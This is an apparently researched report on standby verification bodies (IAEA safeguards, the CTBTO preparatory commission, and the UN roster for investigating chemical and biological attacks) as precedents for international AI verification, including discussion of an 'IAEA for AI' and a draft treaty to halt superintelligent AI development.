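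With both superpowers in favour, the work went quickly. A new group began rewriting the rules in February 1964 and had a draft within a year. The Board gave final approval to *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1965) that September. In 1966 it extended the system to plants that reprocess used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make fresh fuel. The United States began to insist that its customers accept the agency's inspectors in place of American ones. Every customer except Japan objected, because they knew the Americans and feared that the agency might send inspectors from hostile countries. They gave way because they still needed American fuel.

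In mid-1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. Fischer puts safeguards spending at $354,000 in 1965 and $1,272,000 in 1970. Grumm puts the 1970 figure at about $1 million, roughly a tenth of the agency's budget. He counts 40 inspectors that year, who made 172 inspections at 90 facilities in 22 states. That is only about four inspections per inspector, but the department was also working out methods and training people for a new profession.

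### What the treaty took over

The treaty's inspection clause, Article III, was the last big problem the American and Soviet negotiators solved. George Bunn, who led the informal talks for the American side, describes the negotiations in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). The American draft of August 1965 asked countries only to "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent body, meaning Euratom. The 1966 draft left inspection out. By 1967 the two governments had settled most of the treaty, but *Time* reported that they had left "one vital article" blank.

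The dispute was over who would inspect West Germany and Italy. The Soviet Union wanted the IAEA to do it, and regarded Euratom's checks as allies inspecting one another. According to *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (1967), Moscow insisted that the treaty's article on inspection mention only the IAEA, while West Germany and other Euratom members resisted having IAEA inspectors in Western Europe. Bunn says the two agencies' competing claims caused years of delay. Some State Department officials suggested dropping inspection from the treaty to avoid a quarrel with Bonn and Rome.

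Bunn and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, discussed a compromise on walks in the mountains near Geneva. Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. Neither delegation had permission to offer this, so they agreed that each would report the text to its own capital as the other side's draft. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* describes a Soviet draft that the Soviet ambassador had not yet discussed with Moscow. By October 1967, the American diplomat Robert Schaetzel was telling Euratom in *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel* that Washington could accept the draft, because Euratom's members would be able to negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

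The two governments presented the agreed text in January 1968. It requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under an agreement with the IAEA that follows the agency's statute and safeguards system. States may sign such agreements "either individually or together with other States", wording chosen to include Euratom without naming it.

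The treaty therefore took over a named inspector, its legal powers and an existing body of rules. Bunn drew on the agency's 1966 safeguards documents for his first draft, and on the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America, which relied on the agency's inspectors.

### What governments still had to negotiate

The 1965 system covered particular reactors, plants and shipments of fuel, but the treaty required checks on a country's entire civil nuclear industry. When it entered into force in March 1970, its first members had 180 days to open talks with the agency and another 18 months to conclude an agreement.

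The agency had been preparing for this since 1967, when its experts began working out how to follow nuclear material through a whole industry by dividing plants into areas and comparing what went in with what came out. The staff had also drafted a model agreement from the existing rules and tried it out on Finland. A committee open to all members began meeting in June 1970, and 48 states took part. By March 1971 the committee had produced a model agreement of 116 paragraphs, which the Board soon approved.

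Some of the changes strengthened the checks. The new rules covered all of a country's declared nuclear material, and each government had to keep a national system of accounts. Japan wanted the agency to check only that these national systems worked. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors also take their own measurements, and got their way. Other changes favoured the countries facing inspection. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant, and only at sites the government had declared. In 1991 investigators discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, and the agency had to rethink its reliance on declarations.

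The hardest talks came afterwards. Japan and the Euratom countries refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. Euratom's members wanted to run the safeguards themselves and let the IAEA make spot checks. In the end both agencies inspected, and Euratom's inspectors spent more days in each plant. Euratom's members and the IAEA signed an agreement in April 1973, but it did not take effect until February 1977, and they were still settling details for some plants in 1979. Japan's agreement took effect in December 1977. Treaty inspections in West Germany therefore began more than eight years after the treaty opened for signature, even though the inspectorate already existed.

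### Would the treaty have been later or weaker without the agency?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have been weaker without the IAEA. The American and Soviet governments both wanted a treaty by the mid-1960s, and by 1967 they had agreed on most of the text, which still contained nothing on inspection. Without the agency, the easiest course would have been to sign with the inspection article missing or with a promise to work it out later. The United States had already tried a vague article and then no article at all. The IAEA had the only inspection system that both superpowers had helped to create, so they had something specific to argue over and eventually accept.

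A new agency might have taken less time than the IAEA did. The IAEA needed ten years to go from its first safeguards employee to a nearly complete set of rules, but for the first five it was fighting its own members. Once the Soviet Union began supporting safeguards, the main rewrite took a year. But the people who rewrote the rules had the 1961 version to correct and some experience of inspection. A new body would also have needed a statute and agreement on who sat on its board, which had taken nearly three years in the 1950s. A delay of several years seems more plausible than one of ten, and the two-year deadline for the first agreements would have been very hard to meet.

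The longest argument in the treaty negotiations was over whether the IAEA or Euratom should inspect Euratom's members. The agency's existence did not cause this dispute, because the Soviet Union would have objected to Euratom inspecting its own members in any case. Without the IAEA, the negotiators would have had no acceptable alternative.

A stronger reason to be cautious about using the agency as a precedent for keeping idle bodies is that its recovery in 1963 and the treaty had much the same causes, above all better relations between the superpowers and a shared worry about who would get the bomb next. By 1968 the agency had been doing real inspections for six years. Its supporters had to keep it going on faith only from 1957 to about 1963, so its history supports patience for a similar period rather than for decades.

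The agency's availability also did not guarantee it every job. When experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, it was the only worldwide nuclear body and seemed the obvious choice. Western governments refused to give it the work because they did not consider checking a test ban a peaceful activity. In 1996 governments again gave that work to a new organisation.

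### The work that paid the bills

The seven people in the safeguards office cost little, but the office existed only because the agency had other work. Its founders had expected this to be mainly nuclear power, but few countries were ready for power reactors, so the agency turned to technical assistance for developing countries and to the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Fischer points out that the agency's statute mentions neither. The agency paid for fellowships, began work on safety standards and opened a laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, to which the United States contributed $600,000. In January 1962 the laboratory sent out its first radioactive samples, which hospitals and other laboratories used to calibrate their instruments. By 1961 assistance to developing countries was worth about $2.3 million a year, well above what the agency spent on safeguards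 even in 1970.

This work gave poorer countries a reason to stay in an agency whose inspections they disliked. It also kept the agency's scientists, director general and meeting room in Vienna in place during the years when there was nothing to inspect.

An AI body could similarly help governments that have no testing laboratory to assess the models their citizens use, train their officials, and distribute reference tests so that results from different countries are comparable, much as Seibersdorf did with its samples. This work would give the body practice in some of the skills that verification needs, but it would give countries less reason to accept inspection. Countries accepted the IAEA's inspectors largely because they needed reactors and fuel from a supplier that demanded inspection, whereas anyone can already buy access to most AI models or download some of them for free. The closest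 equivalent to enriched uranium is advanced chips, but the few countries that control their supply may prefer to set their own conditions, as the United States did in the 1950s. A body that both promoted and inspected AI would also have a conflict of interest, because reporting problems would make AI harder to promote.

### How AI writers use the history

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published an annotated draft treaty. Article III would create a new agency to verify the halt. According to a footnote, the Non-Proliferation Treaty could give some of its work to the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old, but AI has no such body, so the parties must commit to creating one.

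The footnote is accurate and more modest than some uses of the precedent, because it says only that the earlier treaty could assign "some functions" to the agency. But it leaves out the ten years it took to write the agency's rules and the further years of negotiation with Euratom and Japan. If AI verification took as long, a treaty that created its own inspector would go without proper checks for some time after signing. MIRI's draft shows why a government might want to start building an inspector before any treaty exists, but it gives no particular reason to keep an existing AI body that lacks the right members or powers.

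Critics of an "IAEA for AI" mostly object to the comparison itself. Akash Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that governments created the agency after Hiroshima had made the danger plain, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI might cause a catastrophe. The early history only partly supports his point. Governments in 1957 agreed that nuclear weapons were terrible but still could not agree to inspect a research reactor. This changed in 1963, when both superpowers came to see inspection as useful to themselves.

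Wasil also argues that the agency depends on powerful states to act on what it finds. The agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and sanctions and a deal followed, but the United States badly weakened the deal by withdrawing in 2018. He still thinks inspections give governments valuable information, and does not reject the model outright. His point about enforcement applies equally to a new body and one kept in reserve.

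Christina Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, says that people often dismiss the comparison between the agency and AI governance because the technology, enforcement and role of states differ. She examines 24 of the agency's verification tools individually instead of asking whether to copy the whole agency. Independent researchers could build an AI version of its database of news reports, scientific papers and other public information without any government's consent. She thinks AI companies might be persuaded to report more about their models voluntarily, as states do with some of their nuclear trade. Of her three main examples, an inventory of the chips in every data centre is the closest to the material accounting that the agency developed in the 1960s. Krawec rates it the least feasible of the three in the short term because it would require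 a central body with the power to demand the lists.

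## The nuclear test-ban organisation, which works without a treaty in force

Governments set up the organisation in 1996 to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and it has operated ever since without a treaty in force. It has built about nine-tenths of a planned worldwide network of sensors and sends the readings to its members every day. But it cannot inspect the site of a suspected test until the treaty takes effect.

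### Two decades of rehearsal

Experts who met in Geneva in 1958 proposed a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests, but governments never built it. In 1976, they took a much smaller step when the Geneva disarmament forum now called the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts. According to *GSETT 3* (1994), the group was to consider how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events, which include earthquakes and underground explosions.

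The Group worked without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1977 but gave up in 1980, and full negotiations did not start until 1994. In the meantime, the Group wrote reports and ran large trials, mostly using stations that the participating countries already had.

In the first trial, in 1984, countries exchanged short summaries of the signals their stations had picked up, such as each signal's arrival time and strength. A government that suspects another of cheating will want to see the original recordings, because a summary's reliability depends on who wrote it. The second trial therefore added the recordings. Its full-scale phase ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 with 34 countries, according to the Conference on Disarmament. It mainly tested whether countries could quickly extract data from their stations, send it to experimental data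 centres for processing, and get the results back.

The third trial, which was meant to be realistic, began continuous operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. North and Stead report that over the next five years, a prototype data centre in the United States received data from more than 200 facilities around the world. On 20 February 2000 the new organisation's own centre in Vienna took over the work.

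The Conference had instructed its negotiators to take the Group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute's copy of the mandate. The treaty's seismic network follows the layout of the third trial, with primary stations that send data continuously, a larger set of auxiliary stations that send it on request, and one international data centre. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) presents the Group's history as the conceptual development of the treaty's whole verification system, which is a little generous because the treaty also relies on three technologies besides seismology. Ringdal (1996), writing during the negotiations, called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies and gave the Group much of the credit.

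The Group gave the negotiators a tested design and scientists from rival countries who had worked on it together. This probably saved them time, though nobody can say how much. But the trials did not bring about the treaty. By the late 1960s seismologists could already detect tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and the ban still took another three decades.

### A commission to prepare for the treaty

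The Geneva talks ended without consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of them have not, and the most recent ratification among the 44 was Indonesia's, in February 2012.

The treaty also requires its verification system to be working on the day the treaty takes effect. The permanent organisation could not build the system beforehand because the treaty would not create that organisation until the same day. So on 19 November 1996 the signatories passed a separate resolution that set up a Preparatory Commission. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Commission's two jobs are to get the verification system ready and to persuade more states to sign and ratify the treaty. Its secretariat started work in Vienna in March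 1997. Most people call the Commission the CTBTO, short for Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, although that is strictly the name of the permanent body, which does not exist yet.

A state needs only to sign the treaty to join the Commission. The United States and China have therefore been members from the start without ratifying, and they help decide policy and owe yearly dues like every other member. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes Canada's payment as "a legally binding obligation of membership", and members that fall too far behind on their dues lose their vote.

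The 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, which the Commission counts as $139.3 million by treating a euro as worth a dollar. That total is about 35 times what the neutral commission in Korea costs. The secretariat had 325 staff at the end of 2025, two-thirds of whom worked on verification.

### The network and where its data go

The finished network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries, made up of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified 293 of the stations, meaning they met its technical standards and were operating.

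| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

The stations send their readings to Vienna in near real time by satellite, mobile networks, the internet and land lines. The International Data Centre there processes them automatically, and analysts then review the results and publish a bulletin of events. Member states can get both the raw readings and the finished analysis. The traffic averaged 36 gigabytes a day in 2025.

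Each government, rather than the centre, judges from the data whether a country has tested a bomb, so a small country does not have to rely on an American or Russian intelligence agency. But a government needs people who can read the data, and many countries had none. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 of them to set up or revive a national data centre.

One drawback of building early is that equipment wears out before the treaty takes effect. The Commission has extended the life of its major equipment but says it cannot keep running machines that are past their useful life. In 2025 it worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate station equipment, and more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical help. It spent about $158 million in total that year, including $23.5 million from its capital investment fund.

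Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement or arrangement on matters such as customs and tax for the Commission's equipment, and 42 of these are in force. Hosts also have to pay the running costs of auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries struggle to do. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping them, and three stations in Indonesia and Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025.

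### What the network can detect

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US and Russia* (2026). North Korea carried out six of the later tests, in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. The network detected all six, including the first, which was small and took place before many of the network's stations existed.

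This is a good record, but the cases were fairly easy because North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to believe in them, so nobody had to prove anything against its denials. Ground vibrations can show that an explosion took place and roughly how large it was, but not that it was nuclear. The network needs radioactive particles or gas to show that, and an underground test may release very little. After some of North Korea's tests, the stations found no gas that they could tie to the explosion. Even when they find radioactive xenon, the main gas they look for, analysts have to separate it from the varying amount already in the air. The Commission has been running three mobile detectors in Japan to study this background.

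Robert Floyd, who heads the secretariat, told reporters in April 2026 that if any state tested a new weapon, "it will be known to all". He described the network's limits later that year in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The network can detect a nuclear explosion anywhere on Earth if its force equals at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The original aim was 1,000 tonnes. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but Floyd said that the network would never be able to detect those with a force close to zero.

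### Inspections that nobody can request

For explosions below the threshold, the treaty lets states ask one another for explanations, take steps to build confidence and, if these do not settle the matter, request an on-site inspection. The request would go to an Executive Council, which Peace and Health Blog (2026) describes as 51 members elected from different regions. Until the treaty takes effect, there is no council to receive a request and no state has a duty to let inspectors in.

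The current accusations concern tests small enough to escape the sensors. The State Department has raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activity at test sites since 2019, and the United States has since accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. Only an on-site inspection could settle whether such a test took place, and even that might not. The Commission still cannot resolve this dispute among its most important members, despite spending three decades and a great deal of money on verification.

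The organisation can still practise inspections. At the end of 2025 it had 140 stand-in inspectors on its roster and another 96 in training, from 74 countries in total. Those on the roster must pass two timed tests to stay on it. In 2025 small teams tried out equipment in a cave area in Slovakia. China, which has not ratified the treaty, gave technical help there with a new method of recording vibrations.

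The Commission also runs full rehearsals, though rarely. It held one in 2014 and planned the next for 2025, but Sri Lanka withdrew as host, and the exercise was postponed to 2026 and moved to Namibia. Floyd told Chernenko that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. The organisers planted evidence in the landscape. One team played the inspectors, another the government under suspicion, and others the states that had asked for the inspection.

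Exercises like this keep people in practice, but they are a weaker test of whether an inspection would succeed, because Namibia volunteered. The inspectors at Uiju airfield in North Korea did not fail for lack of skill, and no rehearsal can show how a nuclear power would treat inspectors it did not want. The manual meant to set out the procedures is also still a draft, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature.

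### Why governments keep paying

Most members will never have reason to suspect a neighbour of testing a bomb, so the Commission offers them other benefits, of which the best known is help with tsunami warnings. Its seismic and hydroacoustic stations detect undersea earthquakes, and 22 states have signed agreements to receive the data for their warning centres. Cuba and Peru joined in 2025. Researchers also use the recordings to study marine life and the climate, although the scheme that gives them free access is small, with 60 users in 13 countries. The Commission also trains officials and gives equipment to poorer members, and its science conference in September 2025 drew over 2,100 people.

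These by-products help to explain why countries with no nuclear programme keep joining. Tonga signed and ratified in July 2026, becoming the 188th signatory. But the by-products don't explain the large payments well. When the first Trump administration proposed severe cuts to international organisations in its 2018 budget, it still asked for money for the Commission. The State Department justified the request by the need for nuclear monitoring, not tsunami warnings. In a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*, it warned that a weaker network could deprive the United States of "an irreplaceable source of nuclear explosion monitoring data", which supplements what the US Air Force collects.

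The monitoring network has probably prevented few ratifications of the treaty. The United States, China and Russia get its data without ratifying, which may have removed one of their reasons to bring the treaty into force. But this is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because each of the holdouts has its own military reasons for keeping the option to test, and India and Pakistan have not even signed. Without the network, nobody could have checked compliance with a test ban, which would have made the ban easier to abandon.

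### Threats to test and late payments

Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified. It remained a signatory, and the withdrawal had little visible effect on the network. The last of Russia's 32 facilities was certified that December, and Floyd says Russia still operates them and sends the data to Vienna. If Russia had needed to leave the organisation to make its point, it might have switched them off.

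The threat to the ban itself is more serious. In late October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, and accused Russia and China of testing already. Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний* reports that his energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said this would not mean underground nuclear tests. Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first. Floyd has been to Moscow to argue against a return to testing, and has proposed that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, but none of the three has agreed.

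Money has also become tighter. By the end of 2024 the Commission had collected about 95% of that year's dues in dollars and 93% of those in euros. By the end of 2025 it had collected 84% of that year's dues in each currency, leaving a shortfall of about $22 million. Exchange Monitor puts the American contribution at roughly $32 million a year. If that is still about right, the United States must have paid at least part of its share.

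The United States appears to have paid none of its 2026 dues by 23 August. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists it neither among the states that had paid in full nor among those that had paid in part. China and Russia had each paid in part. August is too early to call the US non-payment a default, because a state can finish paying in December. In 2025, China was not on the CTBTO's list of full payers on 7 December but was on it on 31 December.

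The Commission has also faced a funding shortfall before. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in May 2007 because it owed $38 million. Officials in Vienna warned that they might not be able to finish the network, but they kept building it. Having the treaty in force would not guarantee the money either. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty has been in force since 1997, was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, mainly because of American arrears, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

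Members have so far limited the Commission's funding without cutting it drastically. They froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, before inflation, but let it keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, mostly to maintain stations, instead of returning the money to them.

### Is this a case of keeping something weak?

A sceptic can fairly say that the Commission is the wrong example to use in arguing for keeping a weak or dormant body. It has had a large budget for most of its existence and has never been idle. It also knew what to build, because the treaty lists each station. On this view, its history supports building a verification system early and funding it properly, but doesn't support keeping a small office open in case it is needed later.

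This is true of the network. Its 293 stations could not have been built without the money, however long anyone waited, and the money came because governments had already agreed on a treaty text.

The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, had no treaty, no power to demand data and no network of its own, yet governments kept it going through the fourteen years between the collapse of one set of talks and the start of the next. Preparatory work on AI verification is in much the same position, because there is no agreed text specifying what to build. Though weak, the Group had a technical problem that scientists could make progress on whatever their governments thought of each other, and each trial improved on what it had. It is good evidence for keeping a small body that has work of that kind, but not for keeping one that only holds meetings.

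The Commission's inspection division is the part closest to a dormant body. It has 33 staff but may not legally perform its main task. It has kept its skills through constant training, which it can afford because it belongs to an organisation that governments already value for its data. If the division had stood alone, without ever having carried out an inspection, it would have found it much harder to ask for money every year since 1997.

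## The UN roster for investigating chemical and biological attacks

The test-ban organisation trains its stand-in inspectors from a large budget. The UN spends much less on preparing to investigate chemical and biological attacks. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster, and a standing rule lets the Secretary-General call on them. Nobody used this arrangement, known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism, between 1992 and March 2013, when the Syrian government asked for an investigation.

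### A trigger without an inspectorate

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it did not assign anyone to investigate breaches. The UN General Assembly gave the Secretary-General that job in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed the decision in 1988. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) looks after the resulting procedure, known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains that any member state can report an alleged attack. The Secretary-General can then launch an investigation, send a team to the site and report the results to all members.

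The decision to investigate needs no vote, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it and rival governments cannot deadlock over it as they did in the Korean commission. But the General Assembly cannot order a country to admit the team, so the Secretary-General has to negotiate access with that country.

The UN General Assembly also asked for lists of experts who could leave at short notice and of laboratories that could test samples. In 1990 it endorsed detailed guidelines, and in 2007 UNODA convened experts who updated the technical appendices, mainly on biology. The roster consists of "qualified experts" who go into the field, "expert consultants" who advise on planning and reporting, and laboratories that analyse the samples the team brings back.

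The Mechanism can do without a permanent staff of inspectors because it has work only after someone alleges an attack. Investigators of poison gas may wait decades for a case, unlike nuclear inspectors, who always have fuel to count. Toxicologists, epidemiologists and defence laboratories practise most of the necessary skills in their ordinary jobs. However, people on a roster rarely work together, and their employers have to release them for an investigation.

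The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took over most of the chemical work when it opened in 1997. It investigates alleged attacks in countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, leaving the Secretary-General to investigate those in the few countries that have not. There is no such organisation for biological weapons, so the Mechanism is the only international means of investigating their use.

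UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists only three countries where the UN has investigated under the current guidelines: Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and Syria in 2013. The Syrian case went to the UN because Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### From the Syrian request to the final report

The mission's final report, published in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), gives most of the dates.

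| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Syria reports a chemical attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, and blames rebels |
| 20 March | Syria asks for an investigation |
| 21 March | Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon sets up the mission; France and Britain ask him to include other sites |
| 26 March | Ban appoints Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, to lead it |
| 2 April | The team assembles in The Hague |
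| 7 April | An advance party flies to Cyprus, where it waits until 12 May |
| 24 June–6 July | Investigators make two trips to Turkey |
| 13–14 August | The UN and Syria agree the terms of access |
| 18 August | The team travels to Damascus |
| 21 August | Sarin, a nerve agent, hits the Damascus suburb of Ghouta |
| 26–29 August | The team investigates in Ghouta during daily five-hour ceasefires |
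| 16 September | Ban issues the Ghouta report |
| 25–30 September | The team makes a second visit to Syria |
| 13 December | Ban sends the final report to the General Assembly and Security Council |

Ban formally established the mission one day after the request and had a team in The Hague twelve days later. The team then waited four and a half months to enter Syria. Sellström explained the delay in the Carnegie Endowment's *Searching for the Smoking Gun* (2014). Syria had asked the UN to investigate a single site, but other governments had reported attacks elsewhere, and Ban would send the team only if it could also visit some of those places. Syria objected to unfriendly governments having a say in what the UN investigated on its territory.

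The rule that any member state can report an attack therefore made the mission easy to start but hard to deploy. Ban could probably have got the team in sooner by accepting Syria's terms. But the team would have examined only Syria's own allegation, and few other governments would have trusted the result.

The wait ruined much of the evidence at Khan al-Asal. Fighting kept the team from visiting the site, and after six months any samples taken there would have been nearly worthless. The Syrian government could not find the blood samples it had taken at the time, and the team's own tests on two survivors found no trace of a chemical agent. Russia submitted a report of sarin in samples from the site, but the team could not verify who had handled them on the way to the laboratory. The team had to rely on interviews and the records of five hospitals, and concluded from them that an organophosphorus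 compound, one of a class that includes sarin, had caused the mass poisoning.

The investigators obtained evidence in one case despite their lack of access. A woman from Saraqueb, in northern Syria, had died on her way to a hospital in Turkey after an attack on 29 April. Members of the team observed her autopsy, and most of the organ samples showed exposure to sarin. They also sought evidence from a neighbouring country about an attack in Aleppo, but found none.

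Ghouta was the largest attack, and the team was already in Damascus when it happened. Syria still did not let the investigators into the suburb until Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, had come to negotiate. They arrived five days after the attack and could still take samples and examine the rockets. If the talks over Khan al-Asal had lasted another month, the team would have been outside Syria and would have had to negotiate entry to the country as well. The Mechanism deserves some credit for the team's presence in Damascus, but much of it was luck.

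In all, governments reported 16 incidents to the UN. The mission judged the information on seven of them good enough to pursue and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five. It had no mandate to say who had used them, and Sellström told the Carnegie Endowment that the evidence did not show who had. In 2015 the Security Council set up a separate body to identify the attackers, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. Russia could do this because the Council had to extend that body's mandate, whereas the Secretary-General's Mechanism has no expiry date.

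The investigation did not bring about Syria's disarmament. American threats of force had more to do with it, and the United States and Russia agreed on 14 September that Syria should give up its chemical weapons, two days before Ban issued the Ghouta report. But according to *Lessons learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review the OPCW commissioned, the investigation did help with the practical side of disarmament by giving the OPCW working relations with UN staff and the Syrian authorities, and some knowledge of conditions on the ground, before the much larger job of removing the weapons began.

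### What the Mechanism supplied and what the UN borrowed

The Mechanism gave Ban the legal authority to act at once. It also gave the investigators agreed procedures and the basis for a standard questionnaire, which they sent to each government that reported an attack. They could use the answers to screen out weak allegations without appearing to take sides.

The investigation in Syria made little use of the Mechanism's roster of experts, the part that most resembles an inspectorate. According to the Stimson Center's *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, the team on standby came from the OPCW and the World Health Organization (WHO). The OPCW supplied experts for the fact-finding, and the WHO supplied technical support on medical matters, such as assessing patients' symptoms. Five European laboratories that the OPCW had already approved tested the samples.

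The UN could borrow all this quickly because it had recently agreed on terms for cooperation. It had signed a memorandum with the WHO in January 2011 on support for such investigations, and an arrangement with the OPCW in September 2012, six months before Syria's request. Neither agreement would have cost much, and without them the UN would have had to negotiate terms during a crisis. In 2013 they were probably more useful than the two decades spent keeping lists of names.

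Sellström had been a chief inspector with the UN's first weapons inspectorate in Iraq and a senior adviser to its successor, according to The Local's *Swede to lead Syria chemical weapons probe* (2013). He had no training in inspection when he started in Iraq and learned on the job. Both bodies had closed by 2013, so part of the UN's ability to investigate in Syria survived only because a former inspector was still working in the field and willing to go.

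Even the OPCW, a permanent organisation with professional inspectors, was out of practice at this sort of work. Trapp, who reviewed the later disarmament mission, writes that sixteen years of routine checks had left it with habits that did not suit emergencies. Its contingency plans had never had a real test, and it had lost depth in several areas as the routine work declined. It did have a head start of about a year, because it had begun preparing for Syria in 2012 with scenarios and inspector exercises.

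The Syrian case is therefore good evidence for keeping a legal trigger and agreements with organisations that can lend people, but much weaker evidence for keeping a roster, since the UN hardly used its own.

### What the UN found wrong

Three days after sending out the final report, Ban praised the Mechanism but wanted better "preparedness of the technical teams" and better cooperation between the partner organisations (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *UN Secretary-General speaks at the Security Council*, 2013). He proposed a review, and UNODA held workshops for it in New York and in Glion, Switzerland.

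Kane presented the results to member states in March 2015. According to UNODA's *High Representative briefs member States on the lessons-learned exercise* (2015), the recommendations covered activating the Mechanism, keeping a mission united and consistent, partnering with other organisations, training, and sharing information. Kane also asked governments to help pay for regular courses for the experts on the roster.

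UNODA concluded in *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2015) that the Mechanism was effective, impartial and objective. UNODA runs the Mechanism with money from interested donors, so this verdict is weak evidence. The faults the report lists are more informative. They were in training and in organisations' habits of working together, while the resolutions and guidelines were still good enough to support a difficult investigation after two decades of disuse. The closed organisations that Dijkstra and colleagues studied show much the same pattern.

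### Keeping the list alive

UNODA has since concentrated on biological attacks, where it has no equivalent of the OPCW to draw on. The January issue of UNODA's newsletter on the roster, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), listed 660 qualified experts, 131 consultants and 97 laboratories at the end of 2025. The next issue of UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) put the figures at 649, 139 and 102 by July. Five people maintain the roster, and one of them also heads UNODA's branch for weapons of mass destruction.

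Not all of those experts would be available for an investigation at short notice. Once a year UNODA runs a call-out exercise to see who responds and is available, and it gives governments the results for their own nominees on request. In April 2026 it also asked everyone on the roster to update their details, including qualifications and contact information. Without such checks, the roster would gradually fill with people who have retired or changed jobs.

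Training reaches only some of the experts on the roster. In July 2026, 16 experts from 11 countries took a two-week basic course in Johannesburg, where they planned a mission, took samples, held interviews and wrote a situation report. It was the seventh basic course since UNODA started its present training programme in 2022. If the others were about the same size, roughly 110 people have taken the course, or about a sixth of the qualified experts. Some of the rest trained earlier, but skills fade, and the certificate for shipping infectious samples expires after two years. In October 2025, UNODA held its first refresher course for people whose basic training was more than five years old.

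UNODA has scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Separately, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, runs exercises for the laboratories, sending them samples of toxins, bacteria and viruses to check the quality of their work. The institute also held a workshop with the US State Department in September 2025 that produced a handbook and a draft template for agreements between laboratories and the UN. Without such agreements, the UN might obtain samples from an attack before settling who may test them.

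All of this depends on voluntary contributions. UNODA warned in January 2026 that funding for the year was "less predictable" and that it might have to do less. In March Britain gave a further $847,500, which is about 0.6% of the test-ban organisation's annual budget but a large sum for a programme of this size. UNODA ran three courses between May and mid-July. For the rest of 2026, Canada is helping to pay for every scheduled course and the simulation, and Britain for most of them. The roster costs little enough for two governments to sustain, but a budget cut in either one could halt much of the training.

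Reliance on a few Western donors could also hurt the Mechanism's credibility. UNODA describes Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region as underrepresented on the roster, and plans workshops there to attract more nominations. Sellström has found that many governments outside the West regard weapons inspections as a Western tool. If one of these governments were accused of an attack, it could more easily dismiss a largely European team, however good the team's work.

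### The gap in the biological convention

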